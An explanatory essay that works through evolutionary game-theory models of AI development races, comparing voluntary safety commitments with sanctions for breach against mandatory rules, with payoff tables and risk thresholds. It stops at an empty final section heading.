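# Voluntary Binding Commitments to Safe AI Development, with Sanctions for Breach

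## Why developers may skip safety, and when that is a problem

A voluntary binding commitment to safe AI development is a promise to follow safe procedures. A developer can refuse to sign, but one that signs and then breaks the promise faces a penalty. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) analyzed the idea formally in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* and argued that such promises can make developers cautious where it matters without discouraging useful risk-taking.

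Suppose two bakeries share a street, and some of their customers have a nut allergy. The town council could impose a common rule that forbids nuts in every bakery's kitchen, whether or not the bakers agree. Or each baker could make an unsanctioned pledge by hanging up a sign that promises a nut-free kitchen, with no agreed penalty for using nuts anyway. If consumer law fines bakers for false signs, the same sign becomes an enforced pledge, because the baker can be punished for breaking a promise he chose to make. Under a voluntary binding commitment, the two bakers sign an agreement to keep nuts out, and the agreement sets a penalty for whoever breaks it. A baker who doesn't sign can keep using nuts without owing a penalty.

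A baker who declines to sign is a holdout, and one who signs but then uses almonds is a cheater. The other signatory might impose a peer sanction on the cheater by no longer sharing a delivery van, though this would slow her own deliveries too. Peer sanctions usually disadvantage whoever imposes them. An institutional sanction comes from a body outside the competition, such as a bakers' guild. For AI, Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations. An unconditional sanction penalizes anyone who acts unsafely, including holdouts.

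A signature is informative because the signer could have refused. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes committing as giving up options to influence others, and asking for a commitment as a way to find out what the other side intends. But whether AI developers need such commitments depends on what they would do without them.

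### A race for a prize

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a mathematical model of that situation because data on an AI race are hard to get. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020 adds that belief in a race can produce one, even if the belief was false at first.

Two developers race to dominate some area of AI, which takes W steps. In every round, each developer chooses between two actions. SAFE means following precautions, which costs c and moves the developer one step forward. UNSAFE means skipping them, which costs nothing and moves the developer s steps forward, where s is greater than 1. A developer that always plays SAFE therefore needs W rounds, while one that always plays UNSAFE needs W/s. The first to finish wins a prize B, and the two split it if they tie. The market also pays out a smaller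 sum b each round, which the developers share in proportion to their speed.

But playing UNSAFE risks a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p_r for a developer that always plays UNSAFE, half that for one that plays UNSAFE half the time, and zero for one that always plays SAFE.

The usual values are b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. In each round, two SAFE developers split a market income of 4 and pay 1 each in safety costs, leaving each with 1. A SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE one receives the slower developer's share, 1.6, and keeps 0.6 after costs, while its rival gets 2.4. Two UNSAFE developers get 2 each. UNSAFE therefore earns more within a single round, whatever the other developer does. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same four payoffs in races between language models, and there too the only disadvantage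 of UNSAFE comes later, through accumulated risk.

These sums are tiny next to the prize. Spread over 100 rounds, half of 10,000 comes to 50 a round for each of two SAFE developers. An UNSAFE developer finishes in about 67 rounds, so the whole prize is worth 150 a round to it, and half the prize 75. Adding the market income gives the average payoff per round to the developer named on the left:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
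|---|---|---|
| **Developer plays SAFE** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer plays UNSAFE** | 152.4 × (1 − p_r) | 77 × (1 − p_r) |

When p_r is 0.6, a developer that always skips safety is more likely than not to lose everything. Yet against a SAFE rival, UNSAFE still averages about 61, compared with 51 for SAFE. Against an UNSAFE rival, it averages about 31, compared with 0.6 for SAFE. Skipping safety therefore gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. But if both developers skip it, they get about 31 each, when they could have had 51 each by both playing SAFE. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

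The prisoner's dilemma depends on that 0.6, which follows from the model's assumption that the SAFE developer gets none of the prize even if its UNSAFE rival has a disaster. If the prize went to the SAFE developer in that event, SAFE against UNSAFE would average roughly 60 a round at this level of risk, far more than the 31 from also playing UNSAFE, and the dilemma would disappear. Whether a failed leader leaves anything for the runner-up surely varies by technology. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar but broader point that existing models largely assume the winner takes all, while AI development need not be an arms race if institutions and markets favour cooperation, for instance through shared safety benchmarks and joint testing.

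### How unsafe behaviour spreads

The model uses evolutionary game theory, which treats payoffs as success and assumes that others copy the successful, so developers need not work out this table for themselves. In a population of 100 developers, pairs meet and race. Now and then one developer compares its results with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is how much better the other has done and β measures how strongly success sways the choice. At β = 0, the chance of copying is 50 per cent whatever the gap. At β = 0.1, a gap of 10 makes copying about 73 per cent likely. Occasionally a developer also tries a strategy at random, which keeps the population from staying in one state permanently. The model predicts the share of time that the population spends in each state over the long run.

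The test for which strategy wins is called risk dominance. Strategy A is risk-dominant against strategy B if a lone A player is more likely to take over a population of B players than a lone B player is to take over a population of A players. In a large population, this holds when A's payoffs against A and against B add up to more than B's payoffs against the same two opponents. A then does better on average than B against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy.

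### Three zones of risk

When would the two developers do better together by playing SAFE? When 51 is more than 77 × (1 − p_r), which happens once p_r passes 0.34. The market income barely affects this figure, so a simpler formula comes from leaving it out. Two SAFE developers then get B/2W each per round, and two UNSAFE ones get (1 − p_r) × sB/2W. B and W cancel, and SAFE is better for the pair whenever

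p_r > 1 − 1/s,

which is 0.33 for s = 1.5.

Competition asks more than that. SAFE spreads only if it is risk-dominant, so 51 + 0.6 has to exceed (152.4 + 77) × (1 − p_r), and that takes a p_r of about 0.775. The simpler formula again drops the market income. An UNSAFE developer wins a whole prize from a SAFE rival and half a prize alongside an UNSAFE one, which makes three halves, all of them earned at speed s. A SAFE developer wins half a prize from a SAFE rival and nothing from an UNSAFE one. Three halves against one half gives

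p_r > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 0.78 for s = 1.5.

The dilemma zone is where p_r is between 0.33 and 0.78. Here the developers would earn more if both were careful, but others copy the careless strategy. This is the only zone in the model where there is a reason to intervene, and it covers about 44 per cent of all possible values of p_r.

When p_r is below 0.33, in the low-risk zone, developers also skip safety, but here both benefit from doing so. At p_r = 0.1, two UNSAFE developers average 69 each, against 51 for two SAFE ones. Sanctions that make them play SAFE here lower their payoffs, which is what "over-regulation" means in the model. Above 0.78, in the high-risk zone, the risk itself is enough to deter developers from skipping safety. At p_r = 0.9, a developer that skips safety against a SAFE rival averages 15, when it could have averaged 51 by playing SAFE. The paper predicts that regulation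 will have no effect there, because SAFE is already the norm.

The payoff table also shows that the dilemma zone contains two different problems. Up to a risk of about 0.67, UNSAFE beats SAFE whatever the rival does, so a developer would gain by cutting corners even if it were certain that its rival would be careful. From there to the top of the zone, UNSAFE is better only against an UNSAFE rival. At p_r = 0.7, a developer facing a SAFE rival gets 51 by playing SAFE and 46 by playing UNSAFE, but against an UNSAFE rival it gets 0.6 by playing SAFE and 23 by playing UNSAFE. At that risk, a developer cuts corners only for fear that its rival will, so two developers that trusted each other would have no reason to do so.

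A bigger speed advantage raises both boundaries. If skipping safety doubles a developer's speed, the dilemma zone runs from 0.5 to 0.83, and if it triples the speed, from 0.67 to 0.89. The dilemma zone narrows because the low-risk zone expands into it. With a threefold speed advantage, even a 60 per cent chance of disaster is a risk that developers should take under the model.

### Whose benefit the zones measure

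That result seems less strange given that "best for the group" means the highest average payoff for the developers themselves. The average leaves out customers, bystanders and anyone else a disaster might hurt. "Low-risk" is also relative, because at s = 1.5 the low-risk zone includes races in which a developer that skips safety has a three in ten chance of disaster.

In one variant of the model, a disaster also takes some or all of the earnings of the risk-taker's rival. In a short race this did not move the boundaries, because a SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE one averages only 0.6 a round, as the table shows, and has almost nothing left to lose. Other models assume heavier shared damage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each set their pace anywhere between a complete pause and full speed, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Even then, racing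 at full speed can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone, although safety research advances nearly as fast as development.

The low-risk zone also depends on a second assumption, that an early prize is worth more than a late one. Two SAFE developers and two UNSAFE developers split the same 10,000, but the UNSAFE pair finishes in 67 rounds instead of 100. UNSAFE looks better for the group because the model averages earnings per round. Adding up earnings over the whole race instead gives each SAFE developer 5,100 and each UNSAFE one about 5,133 before any disaster, so a 1 per cent risk of disaster is enough to make SAFE the better choice for both. It's reasonable to put some value on speed, since useful technology brings its benefits sooner and a developer that finishes early can start on something else. But the claim that sanctions can hold back worthwhile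 risk-taking depends heavily on how much speed is worth.

### Longer races and more competitors

All of this applies to a short race, in which the prize outweighs anything the developers earn along the way. If the goal is so distant that market income matters more, the conflict can reverse. Without the prize, two SAFE developers average 1 a round and two UNSAFE ones average 2 × (1 − p_r), so the pair does better by skipping safety as long as the risk is below 0.5. But a third strategy starts out SAFE and then copies its rival's previous move. With no monitoring, it beats always playing UNSAFE from a risk of 0.25 upwards. Between 0.25 and 0.5, developers are therefore more careful than is good for them, and the paper concludes that policy should encourage risk-taking there.

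The copying strategy does not help in a short race. A developer using it loses a round before it can react, and therefore loses the prize, so the boundary stays at 1 − 1/(3s). The chance of being caught also makes little difference. In the original model, UNSAFE developers may be exposed in each round and lose that round's market income, but the probability of exposure appears in neither boundary for the short race. This holds even if exposed developers also lose their income in later rounds. A fine of 2 matters little to a developer competing for a prize of 10,000, so a penalty has to affect the prize or how quickly the developer can reach it.

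*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence on how people behave in such a race. Participants made fewer UNSAFE choices when the risk to themselves was at its highest, and an evolutionary model fitted to the data reproduced the direction of that effect. Being behind pushed players towards UNSAFE. Real competitors probably react to falling behind too, but the simple two-strategy version leaves this out because each developer follows one fixed strategy from start to finish. The experiment supports the idea that danger to oneself restrains risk-taking, but it does not establish that the boundaries lie at 0.33 and 0.78 in any actual industry.

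The number of competitors matters a great deal. With N developers the lower boundary remains 1 − 1/s, because a larger group shares the same prize in the same way whether everyone is careful or nobody is. The upper boundary rises to

1 − 1/(N × H_N × s),

where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. For s = 1.5 that gives 0.78 with two developers, 0.88 with three and 0.94 with five. The reason is simple enough: one reckless developer is all it takes to beat everyone else to the prize, and the more developers there are, the likelier it is that the group contains one. In a five-way race, competition alone produces caution only if skipping safety is almost certain to ruin whoever tries it.

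## The case for voluntary commitments with sanctions

If fines are too small to matter in a race for a large prize, an alternative is to slow down developers that cut corners. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) added this kind of penalty to the race model. The penalty made developers safer in the dilemma zone, but it could also stop them from taking risks in the low-risk zone, where risk-taking is beneficial. The same four researchers then proposed voluntary commitments to keep the gain in safety without discouraging beneficial risks.

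### What goes wrong when everyone faces the penalty

The incentives model adds a developer that always plays SAFE and punishes any rival that played UNSAFE in the previous round. Punishment slows the rival by s_β and the punisher by s_α. In practice, a developer might report a rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to share research with it.

If s_α is 0.3 and s_β is 1, the UNSAFE developer slows from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5, and the punisher slows from 1 to 0.7. The punisher finishes first, after about 142 rounds, and takes the whole prize. By the model's formulas, it averages about 72 a round, while its rival averages about 2. A careful developer that punishes therefore earns more from racing a reckless rival than from racing another careful one, which would give it 51.

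Punishment helps in the dilemma zone, but it makes the UNSAFE developer lose the race just as surely when the risk of disaster is 0.1 as when it is 0.6. At 0.1, two UNSAFE developers average 69 each. A lone punisher among them averages 72, so others copy it, and once everyone plays SAFE the average falls to 51. This over-regulation happens when the punisher ends up faster than the developer it punishes, which requires s_β to exceed s_α by more than s − 1 (0.5 here). Some risk-taking still survives, because SAFE developers that never punish can drift into the population, and UNSAFE developers do well against them.

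Costlier punishment has a different problem. If s_α and s_β are both 1, the punisher stops moving altogether and its rival crawls to the finish at half a step a round. When the two speed losses are equal and smaller than s, punishers are risk-dominant against UNSAFE developers if

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r),

where r is the number of rounds that the slowed race lasts. With losses of 1, r is 198 and the boundary is about 0.60, compared with 0.78 for careful developers that never punish. UNSAFE still has the upper hand in a large part of the dilemma zone.

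Increasing the punishment further solves this. If both developers lose 1.5 or more, neither ever finishes, and the boundary falls to 0.33. A punisher and an UNSAFE developer then both gain nothing from racing each other, so the strategy that does better against its own kind prevails. Above 0.33, that strategy is SAFE. Han and colleagues point out that this differs from ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment promotes cooperation only if the punisher loses much less than the target.

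A regulator would therefore want to punish UNSAFE developers in the dilemma zone and leave them alone in the low-risk zone. To do that, it has to know how risky the technology is and how much speed developers gain by skipping safety. It probably won't know either early on. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Nobody can predict what a technology will do until people have developed and adopted it, and by then it is hard to control.

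One response is to reward careful developers instead. In the incentives model, a rewarding developer gives up s_α of its own speed to add s_β to the speed of a SAFE rival. Rewarders are risk-dominant against UNSAFE developers when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

If a developer gives up 1.5 in speed to add 3 to another's, the boundary falls to 0.44. Rewards also don't discourage risk-taking in the low-risk zone, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice when the risk is unknown. But a reward does no good unless it adds more speed than the giver loses, and careful developers that accept rewards without giving any outcompete those that give them. Across most of the speed sacrifices that the researchers tried, punishment reduced UNSAFE behaviour in the dilemma zone at least as much as rewards did.

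### What the developers agree to

In the commitment model, two developers decide before the race whether to sign an agreement to play SAFE in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. If either refuses, both can play UNSAFE without a penalty. If both sign and one plays UNSAFE, that developer can lose s_β of its speed.

Signing also reduces each signatory's payoff by ε a round, because the signatory gives up other options. Han and colleagues do not list a value for ε among their simulation parameters.

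The model has five strategies. Players can be safe (AS) or unsafe (AU), and either type can sign the commitment ("in") or not ("out"). The fifth strategy, PS, is a signatory that punishes.

| Strategy | Signs? | If both sign | If either refuses | Punishes cheaters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Punishing committer (PS)** | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE | Yes |
| **Non-punishing committer (AS-in)** | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE | No |
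| **Cheater (AU-in)** | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | No |
| **Careful holdout (AS-out)** | No | – | SAFE | No |
| **Risk-taking holdout (AU-out)** | No | – | UNSAFE | No |

Han and colleagues call a developer that takes risks and refuses to commit "honest", since it never promised anything, and one that commits and then cheats "dishonest". Developers that commit, whether they keep their promise or cheat, drop safety when the other developer refuses to sign.

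### Why signing pays only where safety does

The paper relies on simulations, but the race model's payoffs alone show why the commitment works. The arithmetic here uses those payoffs and initially leaves out the cost of signing.

Two committers play SAFE and get 51 each. When a committer meets a risk-taking holdout, both play UNSAFE and get 77 × (1 − p_r) each, the same as two holdouts would. A holdout therefore earns 77 × (1 − p_r) against either of them, while a committer earns that against holdouts and 51 against other committers. Committing is better when

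51 > 77 × (1 − p_r),

or when p_r is above 0.34. This is exactly the condition under which two developers do better together by playing SAFE. Developers end up signing where safety is worth it to them and refusing where it isn't, without a regulator having to work out which zone they are in.

Without an agreement, SAFE becomes risk-dominant only at about 0.775. The difference comes from races in which a careless developer beats a careful one. Committers never end up in such a race with a holdout, because they know before the race starts that the holdout has refused to commit.

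A developer that sees a rival refuse to sign is warned before the first round, whereas one using the copying strategy from the original race model reacts one round too late.

Commitments can also spread from a small start. A lone committer among risk-taking holdouts earns the same as they do, so it loses nothing by offering to sign. Once there are two committers, each earns 51 from the other. In a population of 100 at a risk of 0.6, their average is then about 0.2 higher than the holdouts' average, and the gap widens with every developer that joins.

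The cost of signing, ε, slightly raises the level of risk above which signing is worthwhile. If ε is 1 and only developers with an agreement in force bear it, this boundary moves from 0.34 to 0.35. If a committer also bears it when its rival refuses, the boundary moves to 0.36, and a lone committer is now slightly worse off than the holdouts around it. A cost of 1 hardly matters next to the prize. But if ε were 20 a round, signing would be worthwhile only above a risk of 0.60, even if committers bore no cost for refused offers. A commitment that requires heavy paperwork or long delays could therefore stop being worthwhile in much of the dilemma zone.

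### Why cheaters need a penalty

Developers who commit and then cheat need to be punished, because their commitment leads a partner to play SAFE, which they can then exploit. Without a penalty, the original dilemma returns. No penalty is needed for those who refuse to commit, since they have no careful committers to exploit.

The table shows the average payoff per round to the developer on the left, before any deduction for signing. The risk is 0.6, and punishing does little harm to the punisher (s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1).

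| | Against a punishing committer | Against a risk-taking holdout | Against a cheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Punishing committer** | 51 | 31 | 72 |
| **Risk-taking holdout** | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| **Cheater** | 2 | 31 | 31 |

A cheater does very badly against a punisher. Cheaters also can't keep control of a population they have taken over, because a single punisher among them earns 72 a round while they earn 31 from each other.

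When punishing also slows the punisher, with s_α and s_β both 1, the punisher's payoff against a cheater falls from 72 to −1, and the cheater's rises from 2 to 22. Cheating a punisher is still a bad idea, since 22 is much less than the 51 from not cheating. But a lone punisher among cheaters can't drive them out, because punishing them brings it to a halt and leaves it with a negative payoff.

Cheaters can take over even though punishers beat them, because some committers never punish. As long as nobody cheats, punishing and non-punishing committers behave identically and earn the same, so non-punishers can become common by chance. At a risk of 0.6, a cheater then earns 61 from each non-punisher, and cheating spreads. Economists call the non-punishers second-order free-riders because they keep the agreement but leave enforcement to others.

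Even with costly punishment, a population of cheaters can give way to one that keeps its commitments. Two cheaters who sign an agreement with each other each lose ε by signing, and neither keeps the promise. Risk-taking holdouts avoid this loss, so they gradually replace the cheaters, and committers can then replace the holdouts. A small loss from signing therefore helps, because it makes signing and cheating slightly worse than not signing.

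### What the simulations found

Han and colleagues simulated populations of 100 developers with the usual speed advantage of 1.5. Whether punishing reduced the punisher's payoff a little or a lot, risk-taking holdouts dominated in the low-risk zone, punishing committers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and careful holdouts in its upper part and at higher risks. Developers were therefore mostly UNSAFE in the low-risk zone, where that was beneficial, and mostly SAFE elsewhere. In the dilemma zone, they were safer when the reduction was small. Cheaters appeared when it was large.

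The researchers compared this with a system that has the same penalties but no option to refuse, which they interpret as one where everyone has implicitly agreed to play SAFE, whether they wanted to or not. When punishing others set the punisher back only a little, this system caused over-regulation in a large part of the low-risk zone. When it set the punisher back a lot, the system avoided over-regulation but left developers cutting corners in a large part of the dilemma zone. The option to refuse improved both outcomes, for different reasons. In the low-risk zone, risk-taking holdouts escape the penalty and outcompete the punishers. In the dilemma zone, holdouts lose out because committers won't play SAFE against them.

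The researchers also varied s_α and s_β over a wide range. At low risk, over-regulation disappeared once developers could refuse. At a risk of 0.6, the option to commit reduced UNSAFE behaviour for most combinations of the two penalties, though not for all. At 0.75 and 0.9, SAFE dominated with or without commitments. The benefit to safety is therefore concentrated in the lower and middle parts of the dilemma zone, and punishment alone already does the job near the top. (The published text mislabels the zones in a few places, for instance by placing a risk of 0.9 in the low-risk zone. The boundary formulas leave no doubt about which zone is which.)

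The success of careful holdouts at high risk is harder to explain from the payoffs. Once the risk passes about 0.67, anyone who plays UNSAFE against them earns less than the 51 they earn from each other, so a population of careful holdouts can resist newcomers. This is consistent with where they appear in the simulations. But a population of committers can also resist careful holdouts, and committers should have the advantage under risk dominance. At a risk of 0.9, both types earn 51 against their own kind, but a committer earns 15 against a careful holdout, while the careful holdout earns 0.6. The difference matters little for safety, because a population made up entirely of either type plays SAFE.

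### When an institution imposes the penalty

If an institution outside the race punishes cheaters, nobody in the race has to slow down to enforce the agreement. The model no longer includes the punishing committer, which leaves four strategies, and the institution reduces a cheater's speed by s_β when both the cheater and its partner signed. This solves second-order free-riding, because committers aren't responsible for enforcement and one that never punishes no longer weakens the agreement.

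Han and colleagues tried penalties of 1 and 0.5 across a range of speed advantages and levels of risk. The results followed the same pattern as those for peer sanctions. Commitments made developers much safer in the dilemma zone without discouraging risk-taking in the low-risk zone, while applying the same penalties to everyone caused over-regulation. The smaller penalty caused less over-regulation, but commitments also improved safety less in the dilemma zone.

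This is probably because a penalty decides the race when it makes an UNSAFE developer slower than a SAFE one, which happens when s is below 1 + s_β. A penalty of 1 works against speed advantages of up to about 2, and a penalty of 0.5 only up to about 1.5. If skipping safety gives a developer a speed of 1.8, a penalty of 1 slows it to 0.8 and it loses to a SAFE rival moving at 1, but a penalty of 0.5 slows it only to 1.3 and it still wins.

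The option to refuse matters because a penalty that applies to everyone, if it is strong enough to stop cheating in the dilemma zone, also stops useful risk-taking in the low-risk zone. In the model, a regulator can avoid this by penalizing only developers who signed. It can then make the penalty as harsh as it likes, because developers in the low-risk zone won't sign. This conclusion depends on the institution never punishing anyone by mistake, since a developer that feared a false accusation would have a reason not to sign.

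The model leaves out the institution's costs and assumes the institution can slow a cheater down. Han and colleagues expect the institution would have to be international because the developers are. They also argue that ordinary legal contracts could enforce the promises without many new legal mechanisms, which seems optimistic if the signatories are in different countries.

An institution could also pay developers to keep their promises. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, modelled a simpler situation in which people decide whether to join an agreement and then play a social dilemma once. Given a large enough budget, rewarding those who complied promoted cooperation better than punishing those who didn't. According to the paper's title, getting people to join matters as much as getting them to comply. The model doesn't include a race, so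 the result doesn't show that rewards would work better than slowing violators down in AI development. But a reward for compliance gives developers a reason to sign, while a penalty for breach gives one only to those who expect others to break their word.

### How robust the results are

The main simulations use β = 1, which means that developers almost always copy more successful rivals. They copy a rival that is ahead by 10 more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues repeated the simulations with β = 0.1 and β = 10 and report the same overall pattern. This is reassuring because real developers surely don't imitate each other so reliably.

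The models also leave out some strategies. One is a cheater that punishes other cheaters, excluded because it would earn less than an ordinary cheater in a population of its own kind. A more worrying omission is a reckless developer that slows down careful rivals. The incentives paper mentions cyberattacks as a way to do this, but both models allow only careful developers to punish. If cheaters could accuse honest signatories of a breach, or retaliate against those who report them, punishment would be less reliable than the simulations suggest.

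The model also has only two developers in each race. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results in larger groups but leave commitments among more than two developers for later work.

A deeper problem with the claim that commitments get around the Collingridge dilemma is that developers still need to know the risk, even though the regulator no longer does. In the model, developers learn it indirectly by copying whoever earns more, since those earnings already reflect every disaster. That makes sense if they race repeatedly with similar technology. With a new technology, they have no results to copy, so each developer has to guess whether the risk is above 0.34 before it decides whether to sign. It may well know more about its own system than a regulator does, but it may also be overconfident, in which case it will refuse to sign when signing would help.

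### What happens if committers stay careful

The result for the dilemma zone depends on committers dropping safety when a rival refuses to sign. If they stayed careful instead, the payoffs from races against risk-taking holdouts would be the same as in the original model, so committing would become risk-dominant only at 0.775, as SAFE does without any agreement. The penalty wouldn't help, because holdouts haven't broken a commitment.

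This assumption doesn't matter in the low-risk zone, because risk-taking holdouts there escape the penalty whatever committers do, and they also earn more. One can therefore accept the argument that voluntary commitments avoid over-regulation and still doubt that they solve the dilemma.

Han and colleagues tested a version in which some committers always play SAFE, and they report similar levels of safety in all three zones. But the paper describes this version inconsistently. A footnote suggests that committers in general play SAFE whether or not there is an agreement. The captions in the appendix apply the change to AU-in, the cheater, which by definition never plays SAFE. This is probably a misprint for AS-in, the committer that doesn't punish. One caption also explains the result by noting that punishing committers still play UNSAFE when there is no agreement. If so, the test changed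 only the non-punishing committers. The punishing committers, which contribute most to safety in the dilemma zone, could still threaten to play UNSAFE without an agreement. If every committer had always played SAFE, the payoffs imply that the result could not have held.

In the model, a developer facing a risk-taking holdout does better by dropping safety than by staying careful. Even at a risk of 0.9, its average payoff is 8 if it drops safety and 0.6 if it stays careful. As before, this result assumes that the careful developer gets nothing if its rival has a disaster.

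*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some indirect evidence. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, people were more likely to play UNSAFE if their opponent had done so in the previous round. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds were roughly 1.8 times as high. The analysis was exploratory, and participants could not sign or refuse an agreement. The result suggests that people become more reckless when a rival is reckless, but it doesn't show that they would abandon safety completely, from the first round, because a rival had declined to promise anything.

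A real developer may also have reasons to stay careful that don't appear in its payoffs. Its staff might object to dropping precautions, or the law might forbid it. The more decent or constrained the developer is, the weaker its threat to drop precautions becomes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticizes existing race models for neglecting the social context of AI development, and here that omission could change the answer.

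Carrying out the threat also increases unsafe development. Imagine that 10 developers out of 100 refuse to sign and play UNSAFE, and that pairs meet at random. About 19 per cent of races then include at least one holdout. If committers stay careful in those races, 10 per cent of developers play UNSAFE at any time, but if committers drop safety, the share rises to 19 per cent. The commitment therefore makes each refusal more dangerous to make refusals rarer, which is worthwhile only if nearly everyone ends up signing. But if holdouts expect committers to stay careful, they do better by refusing. At a risk of 0.6, a holdout would average 61 against a careful committer, compared with 51 from signing and keeping the promise.

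## The case for rules that bind every developer

A common rule leaves no room for holdouts, so no developer can profit by refusing to commit while its rivals stay careful.

Mandatory rules also have an advantage when developers ignore harm to others. A company that considers only its own losses from a disaster will take risks it would avoid if it also counted losses to its rivals and the public. An agreement between companies can account for the rivals' losses, but it may leave out the public's because the public is not a party to it.

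Only a state can compel a company that has agreed to nothing. A company can slow its own work but not its competitors', as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?*, and one that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and the voluntary commitments of leading developers, and called the voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six. This is one analyst's judgement, but his test of accountability is useful. It requires that an outside body be able to see what a developer does, make it explain itself and impose consequences. A pledge without sanctions fails this test because it provides no consequences for breach. A voluntary binding commitment can pass, but only for the developers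 that sign it.

### What a month's delay is worth to a lab

Gan (2026) models this case mathematically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper compares the speed of frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models) when each sets its own pace with their speed when one rule sets the pace for all.

In this model, three labs go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, whereas in Han and colleagues' main model a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk.

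Delay makes the takeoff safer because safety research continues in the meantime. In the model, a year's delay cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. But delay also means more months with dangerous systems in use. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, defined as the amount by which total danger falls if every lab takes one month longer. Total danger is the sum of the monthly risks. For example, a risk of 1 per cent a month for a year comes to 0.12, or roughly an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe.

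A lab that delays by a month on its own collects its final stake a month later, which lowers the stake's value by the monthly discount rate r, or 0.25 per cent. The lab also becomes less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by about 1.08, so falling a month behind lowers its chance of winning from 33 per cent to a little under 32. Because the prize makes up half of everything the labs have at stake, this reduces the lab's expected stake by about 2.5 per cent. The general formula for this second loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of labs, κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the total stakes.

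What does the lab get in return? If all three labs delay, total danger falls by V. If one delays alone, it falls by only a third of V. The delay is therefore worthwhile for a single lab only if V/N is greater than r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

If there are three labs, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. A lab in a race will reject any month of delay that removes less danger than that.

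If a common rule makes every lab delay by a month, total danger falls by the whole of V and no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. The only drawback is that the prize arrives a month later, so the delay is worthwhile whenever V exceeds r, which is 0.25 per cent. If V is between 0.25 and 8.3 per cent, the labs would be better off delaying together, but none of them will delay alone.

### What one rule achieves and one careful lab does not

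The gap between those two thresholds has a large effect on the results.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Three labs, prize unaffected by speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

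Even with a research share of 0.06 per cent, the labs get through the takeoff in under six years, because their computing power doubles every six months and their models speed up the research. The common rule is the single pace that best serves the labs' combined stakes. It isn't necessarily the best pace for society, because Gan leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

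Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. If a single lab adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent, which delays them by only about two months under Gan's formula for arrival dates. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that binding all three labs to the same pace would bring. Milder restraint does little better by this measure. A lab that limits itself to 5 per cent achieves 28 per cent of what a common rule at 5 per cent would, and at 10 per cent the figure is 30 per cent.

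The model also separates two motives for speed, wanting to win and ignoring the harm done to others. If the prize no longer depended on arriving early, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent. If the prize stayed but each lab counted in full the danger that its own research adds, the chance would fall to 33 per cent. Ignoring harm to others therefore explains only part of the race. Labs race at full speed only when they have both motives, because a lab that counts a third of the danger gives every private gain from speed three times the weight.

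### Where the numbers come from

All these figures describe a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then chose κ so that the model would reproduce that share. The threshold of 8.3 per cent therefore follows from the assumed race and does not measure how impatient real labs are.

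The case for a common rule is weaker but still holds if takeoff is less dangerous. When Gan repeated the exercise with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing lab's threshold fell to 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule lowered the risk from 25 to 3.8 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race.

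The best pace also changes with the level of danger. At the lower level, the best common rule puts 0.72 per cent of computing power into research, and the arrival formula gives a takeoff of about 48 months instead of 69. A regulator setting the pace would have to know which level of danger it faced, which is the Collingridge dilemma again, and whether waiting helps. If the labs learned nothing from time spent on safety research, V would be negative in this model, and a rule that slowed everyone down would only prolong the danger.

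### What a sanction would have to take away

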